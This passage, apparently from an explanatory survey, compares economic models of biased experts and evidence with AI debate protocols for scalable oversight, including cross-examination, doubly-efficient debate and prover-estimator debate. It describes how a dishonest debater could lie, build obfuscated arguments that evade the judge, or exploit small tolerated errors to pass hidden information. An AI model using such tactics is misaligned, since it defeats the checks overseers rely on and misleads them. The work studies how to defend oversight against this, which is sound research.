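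A factorisation is therefore hard evidence in the economists' sense, even though A can write down a false one. In the value argument, it works like the document that A can produce only when right. An input that makes a large program crash is hard evidence too. Finding one may take weeks, but the judge can check it just by running the program.

The judge's ability to check claims connects the economic models to the computer science behind AI debate. *NP* is the class of problems for which a correct "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. One expert, trustworthy or not, is enough for these problems if the expert can find the proof. Irving and colleagues' analogy with complexity theory also covers disputes that two debaters narrow down over many rounds until the judge can check what is left.

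Economic models usually assume that the judge reasons perfectly and lacks only facts. Such a judge would already know the factors of 8,051. The models' results apply to a judge who lacks computing time if we treat that lack as ignorance of a fact.

Scepticism also has a counterpart here, with the same weakness. If A could always find the factors of a number that has them, the judge could treat A's failure to produce any as evidence that the number was prime. But nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer. The judge can therefore infer little from A's silence, just as a buyer can infer little from the silence of a supplier whose machine may never have been inspected.

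### When both sides have true evidence

Often both sides can produce evidence that passes every check. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study how a judge should choose a winner in that situation, and present their work as a contribution to AI debate. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists know every case and want opposite answers. The politician believes that 32 cases support one side and 8 support the other, but doesn't know which side has the 32. The politician has time to check four cases from each economist, and an economist who submits a false case loses at once.

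Both economists can submit four true cases, so the politician learns nothing from seeing them do so. But the economist with 32 cases has more to choose from, and the politician can use that. Before the economists submit anything, the politician announces a random ranking of all possible submissions and promises to decide for whoever submits the higher-ranked one.

Suppose each economist submits just one case. Each will pick their highest-ranked true case, and whoever holds the highest-ranked of all 40 will win. Eight of the 40 belong to the wrong side, so on average the wrong side wins with probability 8/40, or 20%. Now suppose the politician ranks sets of four cases. The side with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets and the side with 8 can form only 70, so the wrong side wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. Checking four times as many cases reduces the probability of error by a factor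 of about a hundred.

The ranking need not have anything to do with the minimum wage. Heckett and Conitzer suggest favouring countries with seven letters in their names, since an economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit.

A different rule does even better if the economists know each other's cases. For each economist, the politician highlights about one in every 222 of the possible sets at random. A highlighted set beats one that is not highlighted, and the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide the winner for each pair of highlighted sets. The economist with 8 cases has no highlighted set about 73% of the time, and rarely has more than one. The economist with 32 cases has about 162 highlighted sets. Even if the weaker economist has one, the stronger economist almost certainly has one that beats it, and knows which to submit. Heckett and Conitzer show that the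 error is at most 0.0035%.

The general bounds depend on how many arguments each side has. If the right side has at least *m* arguments available and the wrong side has at most *n*, a random ranking gives an average error of at most *n*/(*m* + *n*). When the debaters know each other's arguments, the best rule's error falls faster than any inverse power of *m*/*n* as that ratio grows. When they don't know them, no rule can guarantee an error below *n*/(2*m*) in every such game.

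The proof of that last limit uses a game in which the right side has all *m* arguments and the wrong side has a random *n* of them. The debater on the wrong side picks an argument as they would if both sides had all *m*, and submits it if they have it. They have it with probability *n*/*m*. The debater on the right side doesn't know which arguments the opponent has, so they cannot adapt. If both sides had every argument, the two debaters' chances of winning would add up to 1. Averaged over which debater is on the wrong side, the wrong side therefore wins with probability at least ½ × *n*/*m*.

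The judge's task can get harder when the right side has more true arguments. Suppose the wrong side holds one randomly chosen gesture from rock, paper, scissors, and the right side holds only the gesture that beats it. A judge who applies the ordinary rules of the game always picks the right side. If the right side instead holds all three gestures but can't see its opponent's, it no longer knows which to play, and every rule the judge could use has an error of at least 1/6.

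Heckett and Conitzer also prove that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether a perfect rule exists, one that always favours the right side. This means that no known method can decide it quickly in every case. A judge can still use a random ranking, which needs no search and may have a tiny error. Calculating a rule's error is fast relative to the size of the table that describes the rule, but in the minimum-wage example that table has about 65 million rows and as many columns.

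For AI debate, the harder problem is the assumption that the right side has more arguments. It holds in the example because the politician is asking which side has more cases. In a dispute about whether a research result is sound, one fatal error may matter more than 32 minor observations. A language model can also word one true point in hundreds of ways, and a rule that rewards having more arguments to choose from would reward this too. Judges could use such rules where they can say in advance what counts as a separate piece of evidence, such as one passage in a document or one test that a program fails.

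### When lying is possible but costly

Many claims cannot be proved, but a source still loses something by inventing them. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) analyses a game in which two opposed sources report a number whose sign determines the right choice, and a source loses more by telling a larger lie. Sanesi and Vaccari build on this game.

Babbling cannot be an equilibrium here. If the judge ignored the reports, each source would save money by telling the truth, and the judge should then listen. The sources also cannot both always be truthful in equilibrium. If the judge trusted them completely, each would have a reason to shade its report when the number was close to zero. Some equilibria still lead the judge to the right choice every time, but Vaccari finds that they require the judge to hold the odd belief that an unexpected report came from a source that deliberately harmed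 itself. He focuses on what he calls *adversarial equilibria*, in which a higher report from either source makes the positive option look better.

Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. As in the earlier example, winning adds 1 to an expert's payoff and a lie of size *d* subtracts 4*d*², so no lie larger than 0.5 is worth telling. Vaccari finds that in symmetric cases like this the judge follows whichever report is further from zero.

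If the number is −0.3, the source that favours the positive option would have to report at least 0.3 to beat an honest opponent. That lie of 0.6 would cost 1.44, so neither source lies. If the number is −0.1, the positive source could beat an honest opponent with a lie of just over 0.2, at a cost of about 0.16. The negative source would then want to exaggerate too, and the positive source would respond by exaggerating more. Once the positive source would have to report more than 0.4 to win, it does better to concede by telling the truth. But then the negative source has no reason to exaggerate, and the positive source can again win by lying. The only stable outcome is for both to randomise their reports. This happens whenever the number is within 0.25 of zero, and outside that range both are honest.

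The probabilities follow from the payoff each source can secure. When the number is −0.1, the negative source is sure to win if it reports just below −0.4. This lie of 0.3 reduces its payoff by 0.36, to 0.64. Telling the truth involves no such reduction but must give the same payoff on average, so the positive source must concede 64% of the time. The positive source must gain nothing on average from any lie. A report just above 0.1 reduces its payoff by 0.16, so that report must win 16% of the time, which means that the negative source tells the truth only 16% of the time. The source on the right side therefore lies more often than the source on the wrong side. It exaggerates because an honest report would be easy to beat. The wrong side wins about 24% of the time at this number, and the judge errs in 5% of all cases.

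These numbers also raise a problem for the theory. The two sources recommend different options in 8.3% of cases, and the more extreme report is wrong in 5% of all cases, or 60% of the disagreements, because a source on the wrong side either concedes or tells a lie big enough to have a good chance of winning. A judge who could reconsider after reading the reports would do better to follow the milder one. Vaccari's definition of equilibrium requires the judge's choices to be the best response to the reports, but by this calculation, following the more extreme report is not the best response. The same objection applies to the symmetric example that Sanesi and Vaccari plot. The 5% figure is still correct for a judge who commits in advance to following the more extreme report, as developers could make a judge do in AI debate.

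### One source or two

With only one source, the result depends on how sceptical the judge is. Suppose the judge chooses the positive option only after a report of at least 0.25. The positive source is willing to report 0.25 whenever the number is above −0.25, so the judge is wrong whenever the number is between −0.25 and 0. This happens in 12.5% of cases, compared with 5% when there are two sources.

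A stricter judge could demand a report of at least 0.5. If the number is 0.1, the source has to exaggerate by 0.4. It loses 0.64 by doing so, which is less than the 1 it gains by persuading the judge, so it lies. If the number is even slightly below zero, the source would lose more than 1 by lying, so it stays honest. The judge is then always right. As with the inspector's report, the judge learns the truth by being sceptical of the source. This is why a sceptical judge can do better with one source than with two, as Sanesi and Vaccari found.

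Every threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 gives an equilibrium in the one-source game. Sanesi and Vaccari show that, for a broad class of lying costs, two standard tests for implausible equilibria eliminate none of these equilibria. They therefore propose a further test, the *skeptical-envelope criterion*, under which a report that a source uses often should not be more persuasive than reports very close to it. For instance, if the judge's threshold is 0.4, the actual number behind a report of 0.4 averages 0.15, and the judge clearly prefers the positive option. Under the criterion, a report of 0.39 should then persuade the judge too, so the source would lower its report and the threshold would fall. The threshold stops falling at 0.25, where the average is zero. With two sources, the same criterion selects the adversarial equilibrium.

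This is why Sanesi and Vaccari use the least informative one-source equilibrium as their benchmark, the comparison most favourable to competition. They acknowledge that the criterion is an assumption about how the judge interprets reports and does not follow from Bayes' rule. A developer who can fix the judge's rule in advance doesn't need the criterion and could set the threshold at 0.5.

To set the right threshold, however, the judge must know how much lying reduces a source's payoff, and a second source makes mistakes about this less serious. Suppose a misstatement of *d* actually reduces the payoff by only 2*d*², so that a source is willing to lie by up to about 0.71. A judge who still uses a threshold of 0.5 for a lone source will be wrong in about 10% of cases. A judge who follows the more extreme of two reports doesn't need to estimate the reduction at all, and will be wrong in about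 7%.

Sanesi and Vaccari's main result in favour of competition is that a second source helps the judge once its lying costs are high enough. This holds against every one-source equilibrium in which the judge sometimes errs, although the cost required varies. As the second source's costs rise, both sources become honest at any given number other than zero, and the judge's mistakes disappear, because the judge can rely on a source that is deterred from lying. The result is therefore of limited help to AI debate, where the two debaters are usually copies of one model and face the same penalties. If developers could set penalties high enough to deter the second debater from lying, they could do the same for the first and would have less need of a second.

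A laboratory experiment with people gives a further reason for caution. A 2022 paper that Vaccari co-wrote compared one sender with two opposed senders who could misreport at a cost, and found that competition did not give decision-makers more information. Participants also conveyed less information than the theory predicts in its most informative equilibrium.

### Penalties for false claims in AI debate

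A debater that lies normally risks only losing the debate, so developers would have to add any further penalty. This is simplest for claims that a program can check. For example, software can compare a quotation with the source text and reduce the debater's reward if the quotation is invented. Some debate experiments already use a program to mark which quotations are genuine. If the program catches every false quotation and the judge ignores those it catches, the quotations are hard evidence and no further penalty is necessary.

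Penalties matter more when checks take a lot of effort and the judge can make only a few. Suppose that each debater submits four claims and the judge checks one of them at random. A debater who includes one false claim has a 75% chance of getting away with it. Suppose also that the debater loses if the judge catches the lie and has a 60% chance of winning otherwise. Lying then gives the debater a 45% chance of winning (0.75 × 0.6). A debater who would win half the time by being honest has no reason to lie, but a debater with no honest case can raise their chance of winning from zero to 45% by lying.

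Losing the debate therefore fails to deter exactly the debater who most needs deterring, because that debater expected to lose anyway. A further penalty *F*, measured in units of the reward for winning, makes the lie unprofitable when

0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25*F* < 0

which means that *F* must exceed 1.8. If the judge checked two of the four claims, the threshold would fall to 0.6. Developers could also pay the penalty to the opponent, which would keep the game zero-sum while still making its value depend on the truth.

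The penalty has to depend on whether the claim is false. If the judge deducts points for claims that sound false, the deduction, like the verdict, depends only on the transcript, so a debater faces the same deductions for the same statements whether or not they are true. A useful penalty requires some way to check the truth, such as a program that can test the claim, an expert who investigates a random sample, or training questions whose answers the developers already know. In Sanesi and Vaccari's model, the penalty also grows with the size of the lie. A fixed penalty for each false statement would encourage a debater who is going to lie anyway to tell one large lie instead of several small ones.

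## Rebuttal and cross-examination

In most of the economic models above, each expert speaks once, without hearing the other. Debaters answer each other, and their replies can help the judge in two ways that separate reports cannot. A rival who knows the truth may reveal it by accepting true claims and objecting to false ones. A reply can also direct the judge to the one part of a long argument that needs checking. Economists have studied both, but AI debate depends on the second.

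### Rebuttal without evidence

Krishna and Morgan study experts who speak in turn and cannot prove what they say. The earlier example of the minister with two advisers shows how a reply can help. The spender wants 0.1 more than the right share, and the saver wants 0.1 less. This time the spender names a figure first. The saver then either accepts it or names a figure at least 0.2 lower, and the minister adopts the saver's choice.

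Suppose the right share is 0.5 and the saver prefers 0.4. If the spender asks for 0.6, the saver can accept that or name anything up to 0.4. The saver names 0.4, and the spender ends up with less than an honest request would have brought. If the spender asks for 0.5, the saver can accept it or name 0.3 or less. The saver has no reason to object, since 0.5 and 0.3 are equally far from 0.4. Because the required gap of 0.2 is twice the saver's bias, the saver is just willing to accept a true figure but prefers to reject an exaggerated one.

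This fails near the bottom of the scale. If the right share is 0.1 and the spender says 0.15, the saver cannot name a figure 0.2 lower, because the minister cannot spend less than zero, so the spender can exaggerate safely. In equilibrium, the spender names the exact share when it is 0.2 or more and otherwise says only that it is below 0.2. The minister then chooses 0.1 in the второй case. The minister's expected loss is about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 when the spender is the only adviser. Krishna and Morgan prove that some loss is unavoidable when each expert speaks only once, in turn.

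They also show that a right of rebuttal can remove it if the experts' biases are opposed. In this example, a spender who says that the share is below 0.2 can let the saver name the exact figure, and then either accept it or raise it by 0.2. If the right share is 0.1, the saver would like the minister to spend nothing. But if the saver says 0, the spender will raise it to 0.2, so the saver does better to say 0.1. The spender is then indifferent between 0.1 and 0.3, and accepts 0.1. The spender gains nothing by falsely claiming that the share is below 0.2, because the saver can then keep the decision at or below the right share.

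Even without rebuttal, the two experts could reveal everything by reporting simultaneously, provided that the minister responded harshly to disagreement. They lose this ability when they speak in turn, and rebuttal restores it. If nobody randomises and simultaneous reports can't reveal everything, even a longer exchange can't either, since an expert can always behave throughout as if the state were different. The advantage of rebuttal is that an informed rival chooses the punishment, so it can be milder. A spender who says 0.6 when the right share is 0.5 gets 0.4, whereas under the harsh rule for simultaneous reports they would get nothing.

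The minister still has to respond oddly to objections. If the spender says 0.6 by mistake and the saver replies with 0.4, a minister who knows the saver's bias should suspect that the right share is 0.5. But in equilibrium the minister must choose 0.4, which requires the same kind of implausible belief as the harsh rule.

The minister must also know the saver's bias precisely. A required gap of 0.21 would let the spender exaggerate by up to 0.005 without drawing an objection, while a gap of 0.19 would lead the saver to object even to true figures.

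More importantly, the saver's preferred decision must depend on the truth. A saver who always wanted to spend nothing would reply with 0 to every figure that allowed it, so the minister would learn nothing about the right share from the reply. A second spender would not help either, because they would welcome a small exaggeration by the first.

### When the reply carries evidence

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies speakers who only want to win but cannot lie. In one example, two friends argue about which of two television channels has the better weekday schedule. An expert has written a report for each of the five days, recommending one channel or the other. Both friends know all five reports. A third person, the judge, wants to pick the channel that the expert recommends on most days but has time to see only two reports. Each friend can show only reports that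 support their own channel.

A argues for one channel and B for the other. The recommendations can combine in 32 ways. For each procedure, Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule under which the judge picks the wrong channel in the fewest combinations.

| Procedure | A rule with the fewest errors | Errors in 32 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| A shows two reports and B says nothing | A wins if both reports are from Monday to Wednesday, or if they are from Thursday and Friday | 4 |
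| A and B show one report each, at the same time | B wins if B's day is next to A's, counting Friday and Monday as neighbours | 5 |
| A shows one report and B answers with another | B wins if B's report is one of the accepted answers to A's | 3 |

If A spoke alone and any two reports were enough to win, the judge would be wrong in all ten combinations where exactly two days favour A. Under the rule in the table, A wins with only four of those ten pairs. The rule never rejects the better channel, because any three reports include either two from Monday to Wednesday or both from the other two days.

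Hearing one report from each side at the same time is worse than hearing two from the same speaker. Suppose Monday and Tuesday favour A and the other days favour B. B should win, but needs to show Friday if A shows Monday, and Wednesday if A shows Tuesday. B has to guess which day A will show, so the wrong side wins half the time. This happens in ten combinations, so there are five errors on average.

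When B can hear A's argument before answering, the judge can ask for a particular reply. Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule accepts these answers:

| A shows | B wins only by answering with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Under this rule, Monday and Wednesday each lose as an answer to the other, although the two reports are equally informative. If A shows Monday, B would answer with Tuesday if the Tuesday report supported B, so answering with Wednesday reveals that Tuesday favours A. The judge has seen one report for each side but knows that at least two days favour A, and in equilibrium A is right with probability 75%. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that in every optimal rule in their model, B speaks after A and the force of a counterargument depends on the argument it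 answers.

People seem to have a similar intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students at Tel Aviv University to answer a report about Tuesday with one about either Wednesday or Thursday, and about 69% thought Wednesday was the better answer. In another question, the opponent has shown that education has got worse in Amsterdam, and the speaker can reply with evidence of improvement in Brussels, Cairo, Manila or Mexico City. Of 62 students, 78% chose Brussels. Glazer and Rubinstein consider these results suggestive and call for more experiments.

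The advantage of hearing a reply is small, however, and a simpler rule can reverse it. In a version with five cities, the judge might require an argument about a Far Eastern city to be answered with another Far Eastern city, and an argument about any other city to be answered with another city outside the region. This rule produces seven errors, the fewest of any rule for replies that uses only that distinction. Requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same group produces only four. This matters for AI debate because human judges usually follow instructions in ordinary language.

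The judge can avoid all errors if A may make claims without proving them. A claims that three specific days favour A's channel, and B wins only by showing a report that contradicts A about one of them. As with the list of 1,000 sales, B can do this exactly when A is wrong, so the judge always reaches the right answer after reading at most one report. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this procedure only in passing, because they want to study arguments and counterarguments, but it is the closest of their results to AI debate.

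### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A judge cannot practically read a list of a trillion claims. Irving and colleagues use the problem of counting prime numbers to show how two debaters can still help the judge find a false one.

Suppose A claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. B asks how many are below 50 and how many are between 50 and 99. The true counts are 15 and 10, but A needs two numbers that add to 26, so at least one must be false. Say A answers 15 and 11. B disputes the 11, and A must then say how many primes are in each half of the range from 50 to 99. Each split leaves A defending a false count for a shorter range. After six splits, A might be left claiming that 99 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 9 × 11. If A had told the truth from the start, B would have had no false count to expose.

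For a trillion numbers, this takes only about 40 splits. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to simulations. A states what the system will look like at the end and halfway through, B says which half contains an error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step that the judge can calculate.

Irving and colleagues' general result concerns *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They prove that for any such problem there is a fast checking program that can serve as the judge, so that optimal play gives the right answer in a debate whose length is limited in the same way. A judge who hears one speaker's proof can decide problems in NP. An opponent's reply takes the judge one level higher in a hierarchy of problem classes, and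 each further round adds another level. When the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check, and that the problem is precisely defined. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

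The final check is also why the value argument does not apply. A can force a win when A's answer is right, and B can when it is wrong, so the game's value depends on the truth even though the game is zero-sum in both cases.

### Preventing a debater from adapting its answers

In the prime-counting debate, A's false total forces a false count at every split. Some false claims don't trap the speaker like this. Suppose a short set of rules defines a map with more regions than anyone could list. A claims to have coloured it with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, which is impossible for this map. If B asks about two neighbouring regions, A can say that one is red and the other blue. If B then asks about another region nearby, A can often choose a colour that fits the earlier answers, inventing the colouring as the debate goes on.

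*Cross-examination* prevents this. The judge asks one copy of A about one region and another copy about a neighbouring region, without telling either copy what the other was asked. Each copy's answer can depend only on the region it is asked about, so the answers A would give for all the regions form a fixed colouring of the map. If no valid colouring exists, at least two neighbouring regions must have the same colour. B finds such a pair and has the judge ask about it.

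*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes how an OpenAI team introduced cross-examination to AI debate in 2019. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long, such as a complete colouring of the map. Nobody could read such a proof, but cross-examination lets the judge inspect any part of it as if A had written it all down beforehand. The result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

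Language models are easier to cross-examine than human experts, who can't forget what they have just said. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can run several copies of a model, or remove the earlier part of the debate from its context and ask it a new question.

Two experts with the same bias have to agree on a lie to profit from it, but two copies of one model may tell the same lie without any agreement, because they work in the same way. Cross-examination therefore depends on asking the copies different questions whose answers must fit together. It cannot expose a false story that is consistent throughout. If every copy of A says that a patient had no fever, and nothing else they say contradicts it, the judge needs a thermometer reading or some other evidence.

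### The doubly-efficient protocol

In the debates behind the PSPACE theorem, an honest debater may have to do an exponential amount of work to refute a lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore design *doubly-efficient* debates, in which an honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computing time and the judge needs much less. The honest side must be able to win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

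Brown-Cohen and colleagues also want debates to settle questions that depend on human judgement, which they represent as an *oracle*, a black box that the debaters and the judge can consult but not inspect. They use two debaters because of the oracle. A 1992 theorem shows that a judge can verify any PSPACE claim by questioning a single untrusted speaker, but the result fails when the computation can consult an arbitrary black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that competition between two speakers can make up for this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended doubly-efficient methods with a single speaker to computations that consult an oracle, so a second debater may not always be necessary.

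If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol with cross-examination is short. A writes down every step of the computation, B points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. But people often disagree, or answer the same question differently on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a review of studies on caffeine and learning, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. For each study, whether it has such a flaw is a yes-or-no question that raters might disagree about. The debate handles every step in the same way:

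1. A estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Suppose it says there is a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in a particular study.
2. A copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole part. If they are 0.62 and 0.81, the result is 0.43.
3. The answer is yes if the result is no higher than A's estimate. Here 0.43 is below 0.75, so the debaters treat the study as flawed and leave it out.
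4. B either accepts the step, in which case the debate moves on, or challenges it.
5. If B challenges, the judge puts that one question to many raters. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to A's estimate, and otherwise B wins.

If B never challenges, the answer at the last step decides the debate. After training, developers can run the protocol without human raters and trust A's output unless B objects.

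The debaters draw the random number together because if A chose it alone, A could give accurate estimates and still make sure that the unwelcome studies came out as flawed. One honest debater is enough to prevent this. Even if A's copy always supplied 0.9, adding the honest debater's random number and dropping the whole part of the sum would give a result equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

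A dishonest debater might still shift each estimate by an amount too small for the raters to detect, and these errors could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that the final answer is not too sensitive to human judgements. If no probability changes by more than *δ*, the chance of a final yes must change by less than *Kδ*, for some number *K*. When *K* is larger, the protocol needs more accurate estimates.

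Suppose, for example, that a plan passes only if a rater approves each of 100 steps. If the chance of approval at each step falls from 100% to 99%, the chance that the plan passes falls from 100% to 37%. A change of one percentage point in the judgements changes the result by 63 points, so *K* must be at least 63.

The number of human judgements needed for a challenge depends on the length of the computation only through *K*, but the constants in the proof are enormous. The judge takes 192*d*² ln 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up, which is about 20 million judgements of a single question even if *K* is 1. It needs this many because the estimate must be accurate to within about 0.17 percentage points, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many samples. With 100 steps that must all pass, the number would be about 4,000 times higher, and the judge would do better to ask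 people about every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the method saves judgements only when *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. A better proof might reduce the constants considerably, but a company could not afford to run the procedure in this one.

Even then, a debater who is right is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning a single debate. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises this chance as high as the developers like. An opponent who sees an error too small to challenge can do nothing about it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can also use this leeway for small errors to convey hidden information without losing.

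The protocol also makes strong assumptions about the debaters and their arguments. The debaters must predict human judgements very accurately. People must be able to check A's argument in full, given enough time. B must be able to find a false step, which obfuscated arguments can prevent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a later protocol to deal with that problem.

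### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of how many bits of the debate and the original question the judge must read. It again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but its judge makes no errors and does not have to consult people.

Any fixed computation on a question of a given length can be written as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. A writes down the output of every gate. B names a gate whose output is wrong, or accepts them all, in which case the judge relies on the final output. To check a named gate, the judge reads its address, its two inputs and its output. With a million gates, the address takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, rounded up.

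The judge cannot do much better. After reading one bit, the judge can choose between two places to look next, after two bits between four, and so on, so a judge who reads fewer than 20 bits can reach only about half a million places with any strategy. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, this judge will sometimes miss the bit that matters. Letting the judge choose at random and make occasional errors lowers the minimum by at most three bits.

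The same trick works for longer debates. At the end of any debate that a program could judge, A writes out the program's whole calculation and B points to a mistake in it. Such debates can decide every problem in PSPACE, so a judge can decide any of these problems by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, regardless of how complex the problem is. The number is still tiny, but 20 is slightly too optimistic, because it is the minimum for questions where every bit matters. If the judging program needs a circuit whose size is the square of the question's length, their bound is 43 bits, and if it needs the cube, 63.

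As the contrast with the caffeine example shows, the main difficulty is measuring human opinion on the disputed step precisely enough, which takes millions of samples. The judge needs very little help to find that step and can check a logic gate immediately. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol, also within a framework designed to consult human judgement as rarely as possible.

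### Which economic result supports cross-examination

In Krishna and Morgan's theorem, opposed experts with a right of reply reveal the whole truth because each cares how far the decision is from the right one. The saver accepts a true figure because objecting would not get them a better decision. This reason doesn't apply to an AI debater who only wants to win, since that debater would always prefer a successful objection to accepting. If the judge can't check anything, the value argument applies and adding a rebuttal makes no difference.

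When a debate has a reliable check, the desire to win is useful. B wins by finding a false step, so it looks hard for one, and it gains nothing by challenging a true step if the check will show that A was right. The minister needs a rival who is willing to accept the truth, whereas the judge in AI debate needs one who will attack whenever an attack can succeed.

Glazer and Rubinstein's error-free procedure, in which A names three days and B tries to disprove one, supports cross-examination. So does Lipman and Seppi's finding that opposed speakers need little proof. Both results allow for speakers who want to win regardless of the truth. The procedure works in the television channel example because a false conclusion requires at least one false claim, A has to make all the claims before B replies, and B knows which are false and can prove it. Cross-examination extends this to arguments that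 are too long to write down, because one copy of A cannot change its answer to suit a question that another copy has received.

The judge's check also has to be reliable on every step B might challenge. Suppose the judge checks any step correctly with probability 90%, and B wins only if the judge finds an error in the step B challenges. The debate then gives the right answer 90% of the time, however many steps the argument has. But if a sound argument has 100 steps and the judge is always wrong about one of them, B will challenge that one and win every time. A judge who picked a step at random would err only 1% of the time.

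## What the speakers know

Most economic models with several experts assume that each expert sees the state exactly and without effort. Similarly, the debates in the last section relied on B being able to find the false step in A's argument immediately. In practice, people and AI systems make mistakes, and finding anything out takes effort.

Economists usually treat imperfect knowledge as noise. Suppose two honest experts are each right about a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If a judge with no prior view hears "yes" from both, the answer is yes with probability 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. Noise can make biased experts harder to keep honest, as Battaglini's test showed, but all these experts lack is certainty about the state. An AI debater may instead be certain that its opponent's conclusion is false but unable to show the judge where the argument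 goes wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

Suppose debater A splits a false claim into 100 steps, which must all be true for the claim to hold. Only one is false. Both debaters know that the claim is false, but neither knows which step is false. Debater B may challenge one step, and the judge will check it without error. B can only pick at random, so it finds the false step 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees a long argument whose only tested step was true.

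The judge sees much the same thing when all 100 steps are true and a dishonest B insists there is a mistake somewhere. If the judge rules for A unless the check fails, A always wins when it is right and wins 99% of the time when it is wrong. If A is equally likely to be right or wrong, the judge is correct 50.5% of the time. Rejecting every long argument that B disputes would be no more accurate, because A would then lose even when it was right.

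B is already certain of the state, so knowing more about it would not help. B has no proof to show, like a rival who knows that a machine is faulty but has lost the inspector's report. B can only say that the claim is false, and it would say so even if the claim were true.

Barnes and Christiano named this the *obfuscated argument* problem in *Debate update* (2020). They had been running debates between people on physics questions, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every question they were studying. Honest arguments were long and fragile too. In one example, the two sides never differed by more than about four percentage points on any final step, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

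Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Suppose A wants to prove that the Moon is made of cheese. A picks a statement that nobody can settle, such as that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even, and makes two claims:

1. That digit is even.
2. If that digit is even, the Moon is made of cheese.

In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, the second if the digit is even and the first if it is odd, and nobody knows which. A can defend each claim in the same way with a new unsettled statement, which makes four claims with one false among them. Seven rounds give 128 claims, one of them still false. No judge would be fooled by the Moon example, but the debaters in the physics experiments chose sub-claims that sounded relevant.

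Sometimes the judge can tell that an argument is suspect. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number known to be composite, but nobody has published its factors. A might claim that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. B can prove with a standard test that the number is composite, so one of A's claims must be false. But if B could always tell which claim was false, B could keep narrowing the range until it had factored the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, since B could explain that testing whether a number is prime is far easier than factoring it. The judge should then expect any mistake in the test to be found, but not a mistake in A's argument. In the physics debates, the honest side had no such explanation.

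*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another defence, in which B tests A on related problems that B has constructed so as to know the answers. For instance, B could multiply two large primes in secret and ask A whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If A can't answer, the judge has reason to doubt that A knows whether RSA-2048 has a factor in such a range. The approach works for only some kinds of problem.

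B's knowledge is still useful, because B would bet on it. Suppose B gains 1 for challenging a false step and loses 0.005 for challenging a true one. A random challenge then gains B about 0.005 on average if the argument is flawed and loses 0.005 if it is sound, so B will challenge only if it believes there is a flaw. But this is a very weak training signal, because only one challenge in 100 succeeds, or one in 10,000 if each step contains another 100 steps.

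### Probabilities instead of a search

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol based on what B does know. B, the *estimator*, says how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the false one. A, the *prover*, then has to find a mistake in those probabilities.

1. A says whether the main claim is true, and B gives a probability that it is.
2. A says whether B's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
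3. B gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A computer draws one combination at random from B's probabilities and works out whether the main claim would then be true. If B's earlier probability was too high or too low by this test, A gains on average by having named the right direction, and B loses the same amount.
5. A chooses one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat the process on it.
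6. At the end, a person judges the last sub-claim, and the debaters settle up in the same way over B's probability for it.

In the flawed 100-step argument, B can defend itself without knowing which step is false. It can say that the main claim is certainly false, that exactly one step is false, and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. These statements are consistent, so A gains nothing at step 4. Each step has a 99% chance of being true. If A picks one and says that 99% is too low, A gains 0.01 when the step is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. The step is true 99% of the time, so A's average gain is zero.

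B has to give probabilities for combinations because separate probabilities would not be enough. If each part of the argument independently had a 99% chance of holding, the whole argument would have a 37% chance, as with the 100-step plan in the last section. That would contradict B's statement that the claim is certainly false.

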